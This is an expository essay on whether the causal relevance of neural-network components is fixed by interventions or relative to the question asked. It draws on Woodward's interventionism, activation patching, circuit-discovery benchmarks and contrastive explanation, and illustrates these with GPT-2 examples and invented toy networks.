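# Causal Relevance of Model Components: Fixed by Interventions or Relative to the Question

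## Intervention, difference-making and the two views of relevance

A factor is causally relevant to an outcome when some change to the factor would change the outcome. Philosophers of science developed the idea, and it now guides much of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers change the value of a part while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. If the output changes, they count the part as relevant to the behaviour.

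Two such experiments can disagree even when both are carried out and reported correctly. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and one internal part has the value 5 while it does so. One team sets the value to 0, and the model switches to "is". Another team substitutes the value the part has on "The keys to the garage", which is also about 5, and the model still produces "are". The first team lists the part as relevant and the second leaves it out. Either one team has missed a fact about the network, or the question of which parts matter has no answer until someone specifies it more fully.

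To choose between these diagnoses, we need to know what we can infer from a change of this kind. The usual starting point is the interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

### Variables, equations and interventions

Interventionists describe a situation by variables, each with a range of possible values, and by equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, takes the case of a lit match that starts a fire among dry leaves. Let M be 1 if a lit match falls and 0 if none does, let L be 1 if the leaves are dry and 0 if they are wet, and let F be 1 if a fire starts. Then

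F = M × L

The equation has a direction. Changing M or L can change F, but putting out the fire does not change whether the match was dropped. Such variables and equations make up a structural causal model. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, define one as having four parts: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model (here, in simplified form, M and L); endogenous variables, whose values the model determines (here F); a function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

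An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it and everything downstream responds normally. In the model this means deleting the variable's own equation, writing a constant in its place and leaving every other equation alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(M = 0) for such an operation, to keep it apart from merely observing that M is 0. A barometer shows why the two differ, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Air pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the weather, so a low reading makes a storm more likely. Forcing the needle down by hand does not:

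P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Not every way of changing a variable is clean enough to count. Woodward's book gives four conditions, which McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, quotes in full. Slightly shortened, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y when:

- I1: I causes X.
- I2: I acts as a switch, so that for some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
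- I3: every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I4: I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through X.

A hose that puts out the match and also soaks the leaves fails I3, because the water affects the fire through the leaves as well as through the match. A hiker who drops matches only on dry days fails I4, because anyone comparing days with and without matches would confuse the effect of the match with the effect of the dry leaves.

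These conditions use causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious. To check whether I is an intervention, one needs to know how I is related to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y, which is what is being tested. The conditions also do not mention people, so a gust of wind could meet them, and a causal relation can hold in a world where nobody is able to manipulate anything.

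### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward distinguishes several causal notions by what one holds fixed during the intervention. The simplest is the total cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or changes the probability distribution of Y, while all the other variables respond as they normally would:

there are values x and x′ such that Y(do X = x) ≠ Y(do X = x′)

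This test can miss a real connection. Let Z = 2X and Y = 2X − Z. An increase in X raises Y by one route and lowers it by the same amount through Z, so Y stays at 0 whatever X does, and X is not a total cause of Y. Yet if a separate intervention pins Z at 0, Y follows X exactly, as 2X. The notion of a direct cause captures that connection. X is a direct cause of Y, with respect to a set of variables V, if some intervention on X changes Y when interventions hold every other variable in V at some value. With Z standing for all those other variables:

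there are x, x′ and a setting z such that Y(do X = x, Z = z) ≠ Y(do X = x′, Z = z)

If we now add an intermediate variable to each route, so that Z = 2X, W = 2X and Y = W − Z, X is no longer a direct cause of Y, because changing X does not change Y when Z and W are both fixed. X is still a contributing cause, for which Woodward requires a chain of direct causes from X to Y and some intervention on X that changes Y when the variables off the chain are fixed at some value. Here, changing X while W is fixed changes Y through Z.

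For X to be a direct cause of Y, some change in the value of X must change Y in some setting of the other variables. Y need not change under every intervention on X, under the likeliest one, or with the other variables at their actual values. Dropping a match makes a difference to the fire when the leaves are dry but not when they are wet, so the match is a cause of the fire, and by the same reasoning so are the leaves. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, distinguishes several readings of Woodward's wording and finds that the 2003 text best fits the one in which three conditions hold together: an intervention on X is possible, every other variable in V is fixed, and Y changes. The claim that X is a direct cause is therefore existential. One experiment in which Y changes establishes it, but an experiment in which Y does not change rules out only the values and setting that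 the experimenter tried.

The definition also includes factors that may not seem active. On this account, a gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have kept it alive. Likewise, a neuron that stays at zero on some input can be causally relevant to the output if switching it on would have changed it.

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, objected that mentioning a variable set V makes causation relative to the perspective of whoever picks the variables. Woodward answered by adding a second existential step. As Baumgartner explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, X is a cause of Y without qualification if there is at least one variable set relative to which X is a direct or contributing cause of Y.

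The answer works only if adding variables to a set never makes a cause stop counting as one, and Strevens proposed a case where it seems to. An experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, and their rate of heart disease goes up. In a model with too few variables, the salty food looks like a proper intervention and bottled water looks like a cause of heart disease. Once hardened arteries are added to the model, the salty food no longer looks like an intervention, and bottled water no longer looks like a cause. McCain rejects the inference from the first change to the second. Baumgartner stresses that for Woodward, whether something is an intervention does not depend on which variables anyone has modelled. Salt harms the heart by a route that bypasses bottled water, whether or not the model includes that route, so the salty food was never an intervention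 on bottled water. This answers the example, but it relies on an unrelativised notion of cause inside the definition of an intervention, which Strevens doubts is legitimate. That reliance is less of a problem in a system whose wiring is already known, because one can look up the routes.

Whether X is a cause at all is one matter, and how large its effect is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as a difference:

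Y(do X = x, in B) − Y(do X = x′, in B)

For the match, this is 1 when the leaves are dry and 0 when they are wet. The existential definition ranges over all values and settings, but the effect has a numerical value only once someone has stated the outcome Y, both values of X and the background. In the keys example, both teams started from 5. The first compared it with 0 and the second with another 5, and both differences are facts about the same network.

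### Types and single cases

Woodward's definitions concern causation between types of event, or between variables in general. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a type-level claim, while "the drought caused the famine" is about a single case. Interpretability researchers make both kinds of claim. They may say that a part of a model is relevant to subject–verb agreement, based on an average over a thousand sentences, or that it was relevant to the word "are" after one particular sentence. Neither claim guarantees the other, because a part can matter on average but make no difference on a given sentence, and large effects of opposite sign can average out to nearly zero.

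The plain test can fail in single cases where a backup cause is present. Suppose one gunman shoots a victim dead, and a second gunman would have fired if the first had not. Preventing the first shot does not save the victim, so the test finds no difference. The standard repair combines two interventions, holding the second gunman to what he actually did, which was nothing, and removing the first shot. The victim then lives, so the first shot counts as the actual cause. Geneticists use the same procedure when they suspect that one gene takes over from another. They inactivate the suspected substitute before varying the gene they are studying.

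### A trained network as a causal model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network carries along a list of numbers, the residual stream, and a stack of layers updates that list one layer after another. Two sorts of parts do the updating. Attention heads carry information between positions: each head computes a set of weights over the current token and those before it, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, typically thousands, and each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed list of numbers to it in proportion. If r is the stream at one position before a layer, a₁ to aₕ are the contributions of the layer's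 heads and m is the contribution of its MLP, the stream after the layer is

r′ = r + a₁ + … + aₕ + m

After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

The network's computation is already a structural causal model. Each step is an equation, with arrows from earlier layers to later ones, and the input text supplies the exogenous values. A component is any internal part that an experimenter can set separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a pattern spread over many neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, people already know every low-level causal fact about such a network, and that they can measure and set its variables more precisely than anyone can for brains, economies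 or the weather. Their formal definition of direct dependence uses Woodward's existential quantifier. Y is a parent of X if there is some setting of the remaining variables, and some pair of values of Y, for which X's equation gives different results.

Woodward's conditions are hard to meet in medicine or economics, but experiments on model components meet them almost automatically. A researcher who overwrites a component's value during a run causes the new value (I1) and cuts the component off from the layers before it (I2). The overwriting changes nothing else directly, so any effect on the logits has to pass through the component (I3). On a fixed input, the rest of the computation has no independent variation that the overwriting could be correlated with (I4). In activation patching, the most common experiment of this kind, the new value is the one the component had on a different input.

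Observation alone cannot show whether a network uses the information in a component. Researchers can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from the component's values, such as whether the subject is plural. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare a successful probe to an instrument that works out from the ripples on a pond which block letters somebody threw in. The information is in the ripples, but the pond does not use it. To find out whether the network uses what a probe can recover, one has to change the component and see whether the output changes.

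Complete access does not make it easier to agree on how to rank components, though. Every head and every MLP adds to a stream that the logits depend on, so a large enough change to almost any of them will shift some logit on some input. The clear exceptions follow from the architecture. In the last layer, for instance, what a head adds at an earlier token cannot affect the prediction at the final token. So if causal relevance means passing Woodward's test for some values in some setting, nearly the whole network is causally relevant to nearly everything it does. Geiger and colleagues make the related complaint that the low-level facts are complete but give people no understanding of the principles behind the behaviour. Researchers who publish a short list of components that matter have applied some stricter standard, and the dispute is over where that standard comes from.

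### Causal relevance and explanatory relevance

A factor is explanatorily relevant if it belongs in a correct answer to a particular why-question about the outcome. This notion is narrower than causal relevance. Suppose the leaves were dry all week and a match fell on Tuesday. The dry leaves are causally relevant to Tuesday's fire, but they don't explain why it broke out on Tuesday rather than Monday, because they were just as dry on Monday. The words after "rather than" state the contrast, the alternative against which someone wants the outcome explained. Harding and colleagues recall an older example in which stressing a different word changes the contrast, so that "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" and "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" have different answers.

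A factor must still be causally relevant to an outcome to explain it. If a man takes birth control pills, the pills do not explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them. This is so even though hearing about the pills might make the fact less surprising to someone who knew little else about him. Explanatory relevance is also distinct from causal selection, the habit of calling the match "the cause" and the leaves a background condition. Woodward counts both as causally relevant before any such choice.

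Objectivism, as the term is used here, is the view that the facts about interventions alone determine whether a component is relevant. An investigator's question determines only which of these facts to look up.

On the question-relative view, a component is relevant only relative to a stated outcome, contrast, background and set of variables. Once these are stated, the facts determine whether the component is relevant. Harding and colleagues read Woodward's 2003 account of explanation in a similar way. They take context to fix the contrast, after which the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is asking.

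Strong pragmatism goes further and holds that the inquirer's interests help to fix relevance even after the contrast, background and variables are stated. Its best-known precursor is Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which argues that explanation always involves context and that to explain is to give people the descriptive information they want.

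## How patching and ablation rank a model's components

Researchers usually identify the components behind a behaviour by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation, or value, with the one it had on another input. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to score neurons and attention heads by how much gender bias each one passes on, and found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network. Almost every component of such a network is a cause by Woodward's definition, so the procedure must add something to that definition.

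### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked at how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, handles sentences with an indirect object. The model receives, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The logit difference measures how well it does:

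m = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

When m is positive, the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this form, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

A patching experiment on this task takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as follows:

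- Clean run: the model processes the sentence above, and the researchers store the activations of all its components.
- Corrupted run: the model processes a similar sentence with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right continuation is now "John", so m should be negative.
- Patched run: the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

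They repeat the patched run for each component in turn. Dividing the change in m by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised effect:

denoising effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats as a sign that the component interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the network. Suppose m is 3.56 on the clean sentence. The corrupted sentence only swaps the names' roles, so m is −3.56 there. The gap is about 7.1, and a head whose clean activation raises m by 0.7 scores about 0.1.

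Putting a clean value into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising goes the other way and puts a corrupted value into a clean run, so that the effect is a loss:

noising effect = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising finds activations sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising finds those necessary to maintain it. The same component can score high on one and low on the other. Ablation, like noising, starts from the clean run. It removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The last variant, resampling, is the same operation as noising.

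The choice of corrupted sentence determines which components the experiment can find. Both sentences here are in English, mention Mary and John, and call for a name, so components that register any of those facts have similar activations in both runs, and swapping them does little. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that process which politician is named, but not those that make the answer a country in both cases. They favour the logit difference for a similar reason: a component that raises the logits of both names equally leaves m unchanged. However, a patch that only removes the preference for "John" in the corrupted run moves m from −3.56 to about 0 and so scores 0.5, even though it does nothing specific to favour "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise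 checking the two logits separately.

### Scores as indirect effects

The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Judea Pearl defined the relevant quantity in 2001, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let x* be the corrupted input, x the clean input, Z the component and Z_x the value Z takes on the clean input. The indirect effect of changing the input from x* to x is

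IE = m(x*, with Z set to Z_x) − m(x*)

The numerator of the denoising score is the indirect effect of changing the input from x* to x. This effect is the change in m when the input stays corrupted and only the component takes the value it would have had on the clean input. The denominator, m(x) − m(x*), is the total effect of changing the input. For noising, the numerator is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x to x*, with the sign flipped.

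Pearl also proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, where "direct" covers every route that avoids Z. If a head has a denoising score of 0.1, then switching the input from clean to corrupted while the head keeps its clean value still removes 0.9 of the gap. Because this identity divides the total effect only between one component and everything else, the scores of different components need not add up to 1.

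Anything between a network's input and output has an indirect effect, so *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) counts all of a network's components as mediators. Patching measures the size of each component's effect, but researchers still have to decide how large an effect must be for the component to count as causally relevant.

### From scores to a circuit

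Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three name movers, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues had used a finer technique, path patching, which passes the new activation only to selected later components. Working backwards from the logits, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads, which accounts for most of the behaviour but failed the hardest of their tests.

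In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with ACDC, an algorithm that tests the connections between components. The researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset, a metric, the units into which they divide the network, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts at the output and moves back towards the input. At each connection it replaces the signal with the corrupted one and checks how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is less than τ, it permanently deletes the connection. In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

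A higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit. The order of the tests can also affect the result, because each deletion changes the network in which ACDC tests the next connection. Conmy and colleagues found such an effect in one of their experiments.

### A network with four causes and one high score

A small invented network shows how far a ranking can depart from the list of causes. It has four components, A, B, C and K, each with the value 0 or 1, and its output is

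m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5

where max(B, C) is the larger of B and C. On the clean input all four are 1, so m = 4. On the corrupted input A, B and C are 0 but K is still 1, so m = −1, and the gap is 5. Noising gives these results:

| Run | A | B | C | K | m | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
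| B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C noised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| K noised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The list includes only A, but all four components are direct causes of m by Woodward's definition. Changing A from 1 to 0 lowers m by 3, and changing K from 1 to 0 lowers it by 4. Changing B from 1 to 0 lowers m by 2 if an intervention holds C at 0, and changing C does the same if an intervention holds B at 0. The experiment correctly gives K, B and C scores of 0. K has the same value on both inputs, as might a component that registers only that the next word should be a name. B and C score 0 because either one alone keeps the maximum at 1.

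An ACDC-style search would return a different list. Suppose it deletes any component whose noising lowers m by less than 1. If it tests B before C, it deletes B, because m stays at 4. Noising C then lowers m to 2, so the search keeps C and returns A and C. If it tests C first, it returns A and B.

### Why the definition cannot supply a ranking

*PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability techniques for non-experts, introduces patching with the question "Which internal components, if changed, would change the model's output?" Taken literally, this is Woodward's test. All four components of the toy network pass it, as do nearly all components of a transformer, so the test cannot rank them. To rank components, researchers have to add a metric, a comparison value, a background, a set of units and a population of inputs. Changing any one of these can change the ranking in the toy network.

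Changing the metric changes the scores. If the metric is only whether m is positive, meaning the model gets the answer right, noising A has no effect because m only falls to 1, and no component scores above 0. With the original metric but zero as the comparison value, K scores 0.8 and overtakes A. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised single-block model. It shows that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its value on the receiving input, and that neither effect limits the other.

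A component's score also depends on the state of the other components and on how researchers divide the model into components. B scores 0.4 rather than 0 if C is held at 0, and treating B and C as a single component also gives a score of 0.4.

The population of inputs can affect the ranking. Suppose that on some inputs A and K are 1 in both the clean and the corrupted version, C is 0 in both, and only B changes. On those inputs B scores 1 and A scores 0. If such inputs make up more than three eighths of the dataset, B has a higher average score than A.

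An objectivist could rank the toy network's components without these choices, by the largest effect each can have under any intervention in any setting, because every component is by stipulation either 0 or 1. This gives K 4, A 3, and B and C 2 each. Real activations have no such natural limits, and if A could take any value, its effect on m could be arbitrarily large. Restricting A to the values it actually takes requires specifying the inputs that produce them, and averaging over values instead of taking the largest effect requires deciding how much weight each input gets. Both methods therefore depend on a population of inputs. Woodward's definition does not, because it requires only that some change in some setting makes a difference.

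Objectivists can still say that all four components are relevant in the yes-or-no sense, whatever anyone asks. They can also say that, once the five choices are made, a score is as objective as any other measurement, and that any two laboratories will find 0.6 for A. This is a fair reply to strong pragmatism, since nobody's interests change the 0.6. But it does not support the unqualified claim that A matters most, which is true under some of these choices and false under others.

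The choice of background matters in practice because researchers often measure a component's effect in one background and reuse the number in another. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally cannot test whether this is safe. If one head feeds a later one, patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute its value, while patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its clean value. No run combines a changed earlier head with a freely chosen value for the later one, so researchers can miss an interaction between the two.

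Kadu and colleagues therefore ran the missing combinations on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They changed an earlier head and measured a name mover's effect again. In the median run, the effect differed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the first measurement still roughly applied after the change, which the single patches alone could not have shown. They call the result exploratory.

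### A benchmark that fixes the choices

When a ranking depends on so many choices, two research teams can compare their methods only by making the same ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for this purpose. Its circuit track covers four tasks, including the indirect-object task and arithmetic, on models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The datasets fix the population, and each input has set partner inputs that supply the comparison values. The metric is the logit difference between the right answers to the two inputs. For the background, all components outside the circuit take their values from the partner input.

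Results in different units are harder to reconcile, because one method may return whole heads and another single neurons. MIB converts every unit into a weighted count of connections. A whole component counts as all its outgoing connections, and a tenth of its neurons counts as a tenth of those connections.

The benchmark then measures a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. If N is the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with every component ablated, then

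f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

In the toy network, a circuit with A alone gives m = 2 and f = 0.6. Adding either B or C brings f to 1, although both components scored 0 on their own.

To keep the threshold from deciding the outcome, MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots it against size. It then summarizes the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it rewards methods that find components which help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and it rewards methods that match the full model, including any components that make it do worse. GPT-2 small has two such heads, the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. Leaving them out of a circuit can push f above 1, which improves the first score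 and worsens the second. Mueller and colleagues regard both goals as valid. So even with the inputs, metric, comparison values and units settled, which circuit is better depends on whether the goal is to find the components that help with the task or to reproduce the full model's behavior.

The results also show that scoring each connection accurately does not guarantee a good circuit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits have an average distance of 0.75 (0 is best), and circuits built from exact patching of each connection reach 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, however, exact patching reaches only 0.49, while a method that approximates the patching effects reaches 0.01. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. Exact patching scored 0.28 at recovering it, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5. They suggest two reasons: they had to run this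 slow method on fewer examples, and the effects of separate patches may not reliably predict the effect of changing many connections together. The toy network has the second problem, since B and C each score 0 but together account for 0.4 of the gap.

The settings of a shared standard may still be the wrong ones. In GPT-2 small, an approximate method reached a distance of 0.03 with comparison values from partner inputs, but a worse 0.28 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark evaluates circuits with partner inputs. They add that the partner input largely defines the task. If the partner sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from naming the indirect object. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025)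 later used MIB to compare methods from across the research community. The common settings make such a comparison possible, but the resulting ranking is established only for those settings.

### What a high rank leaves open

Even an undisputed ranking would not show what the top component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role, because the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. In the toy network, A might score 0.6 because it carries the name "Mary", marks which name occurs twice, or strengthens a signal from elsewhere.

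Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, an early component affects the output only through a later one. In the second, the early component affects the output directly, and the later one reads the early component's signal and boosts or dampens it. Path patching can distinguish them, because only the second has a direct connection from the early component to the output.

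Hu and colleagues also draw a warning from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The immediate breakdown therefore reflects disruption to downstream circuits as well as the loss of the region's own function. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly compensate for an ablated head. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and derive predictions from it, including which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

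Wang and colleagues had already run a test of this kind on the name movers. They hypothesized that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, in which case the copying should work for names in general and be detectable in the heads' own weights. They took the network's internal state at a name, passed it through a head's weights as though the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers passed the same test 98% of the time once the sign of their output was reversed, so they attend to names too but push their logits down. It is less clear why the model has such heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

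## Which behaviour is being explained

When researchers study why GPT-2 small continues a sentence with "Mary", they usually score each component by its effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If they subtracted the logit of "him" or "the" instead, other components might score highest. The subtracted word specifies the contrast, as "rather than John" does in an ordinary why-question. Philosophers have argued about such phrases since the 1970s, mainly over whether they affect which causal claims are true or only which ones are worth making.

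### Questions with a "rather than"

Bas van Fraassen's question of why Adam ate the apple has several readings. With the stress on *Adam*, it is about why he ate it and Eve did not, and with the stress on *apple*, why he ate that and not some other fruit. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter on this kind of ambiguity, also gives van Fraassen's version in which Adam might have thrown the apple away. These questions are all about the same event, yet a good answer to one can fail as an answer to another. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Christopher Hitchcock supposes that Adam was hungry enough to eat the first thing Eve handed him. His hunger then explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear.

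Fred Dretske pointed out in the 1970s that stress has the same effect on plain causal statements. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, borrows an example from Peter Achinstein. "Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death" sounds right, but "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at dusk* caused his death" sounds wrong, even though both describe the same event, because the time he drank it made no difference to his death.

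People often leave the contrast unstated, so the listener has to guess it. In *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, Ylikoski (2001) retells the joke in which a prison priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replies, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest meant to ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than grocery stores.

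Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people guess which alternative a questioner has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. Some participants read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked an alternative. Others rated the same alternatives without seeing the question. The guesses correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgements of what was most similar to the actual event (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). If readers of interpretability papers behave likewise, someone who reads that a head explains "Mary", with no alternative stated, will supply one, and it may not be the word that the researchers subtracted.

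### Contrast in causal claims

Some philosophers build the contrast into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways to do so. A contrast can go on the side of the effect, as in van Fraassen's questions, or on the side of the cause, as in Hitchcock's work on probabilistic causation, or on both sides, as Schaffer proposed in 2005. Schaffer's relation therefore has four places:

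c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Weber and De Bal quote the full definition, in which the starred terms stand for non-empty sets of alternatives, not only for single events.

Schaffer illustrates the relation with a railway switch that Hitchcock devised. The switch has three settings. On "broken" the train derails, on "local" it reaches the station slowly, and on "express" it reaches the station quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. Did that setting cause them to arrive? Setting it to "local" rather than "broken" did. Setting it to "local" rather than "express" did not, because they would have arrived either way, though it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. In the notation of interventions, a four-place claim amounts roughly to a pair of facts:

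Y(do X = c) = e and Y(do X = c*) = e*

The value c* corresponds to what an experimenter puts in place of a component's own activation. The value e* belongs to the outcome.

Schaffer uses such cases to defend causal contextualism, the view that the same causal sentence can be true in one context and false in another. Invariantists, including David Lewis, hold that "the switch's being set to 'local' caused the passengers to arrive" has the same truth value in every context, and that context affects only whether the sentence is helpful to say. Schaffer replies that no invariantist has worked out which rule of conversation explains the difference. He also notes that adding "rather than express" changes our verdict, even though the events are the same.

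The dispute matters less for experiments than it may seem, because it concerns the short sentence, which leaves out the alternatives. Once someone states all four terms, both camps can agree that the railway's layout determines whether the long sentence is true.

Woodward holds a similar view, on which context fixes the contrast and facts about interventions then determine how good an explanation is. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, also separates working out which question someone has asked from judging the answers. But he judges the answers by the scientific background theory accepted in that context, and he goes further than Woodward by letting context supply the relation of relevance as well. Ylikoski combines contrastive questions with what he calls a realist conviction that explanations aim to track objective relations of dependency in the world.

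### The wrong answer as part of the outcome

In a neural network, the contrast has an exact counterpart. The last step of the computation multiplies the final internal state h by a fixed list of numbers for each possible answer. If w_are and w_is are the lists for "are" and "is", then

logit(are) − logit(is) = (w_are − w_is) · h

The difference between the two lists is a direction in activation space, and the preference for "are" over "is" depends only on how far h extends along it. If the wrong answer is "were" instead, the direction is w_are − w_were. A component that pushes h along one of these directions may not move it along the other.

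A hypothetical model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and has three heads that act directly on the logits. The numbers in the table are invented. The middle columns show what each head adds to four logits, and the last three columns show how much each contrast falls when an experimenter sets that head to zero.

| Head | are | is | were | and | are − is | are − were | are − and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
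| Number | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tense | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verb | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The number head alone explains why the model produces "are" rather than "is", and the tense head alone explains why it produces "are" rather than "were". All three heads explain why it produces a verb like "are" rather than "and". The experimenter performs the same three interventions in every case and could measure all three contrasts in the same runs.

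Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" means no more than "Why P and not Q?". Peter Lipton replied, as Miller (2018) reports in *Contrastive Explanation*, that explaining "P and not Q" would require explaining P in full and then explaining the absence of Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Lipton held that we need only cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, the verb head raises both "are" and "is" by 2, so it belongs in a full account of why "are" scores highly, but it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Even if Temple were right, the contrast would still be part of the statement of what is to be explained.

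Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, measured this effect in a real network. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The researchers removed from the model's internal representation the directions that allow a linear classifier to detect this overlap. If p is a probability before the removal and q the probability after it, their measure is

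δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

where the fact is the model's answer and the foil is the answer to compare it with. For "entailment" rather than "neutral", removing the overlap information had an effect of 0.433. For "entailment" rather than "contradiction", the effect was 0.006. A researcher who listed every factor with an effect above 0.05 would include word overlap in one explanation of "entailment" and leave it out of the other.

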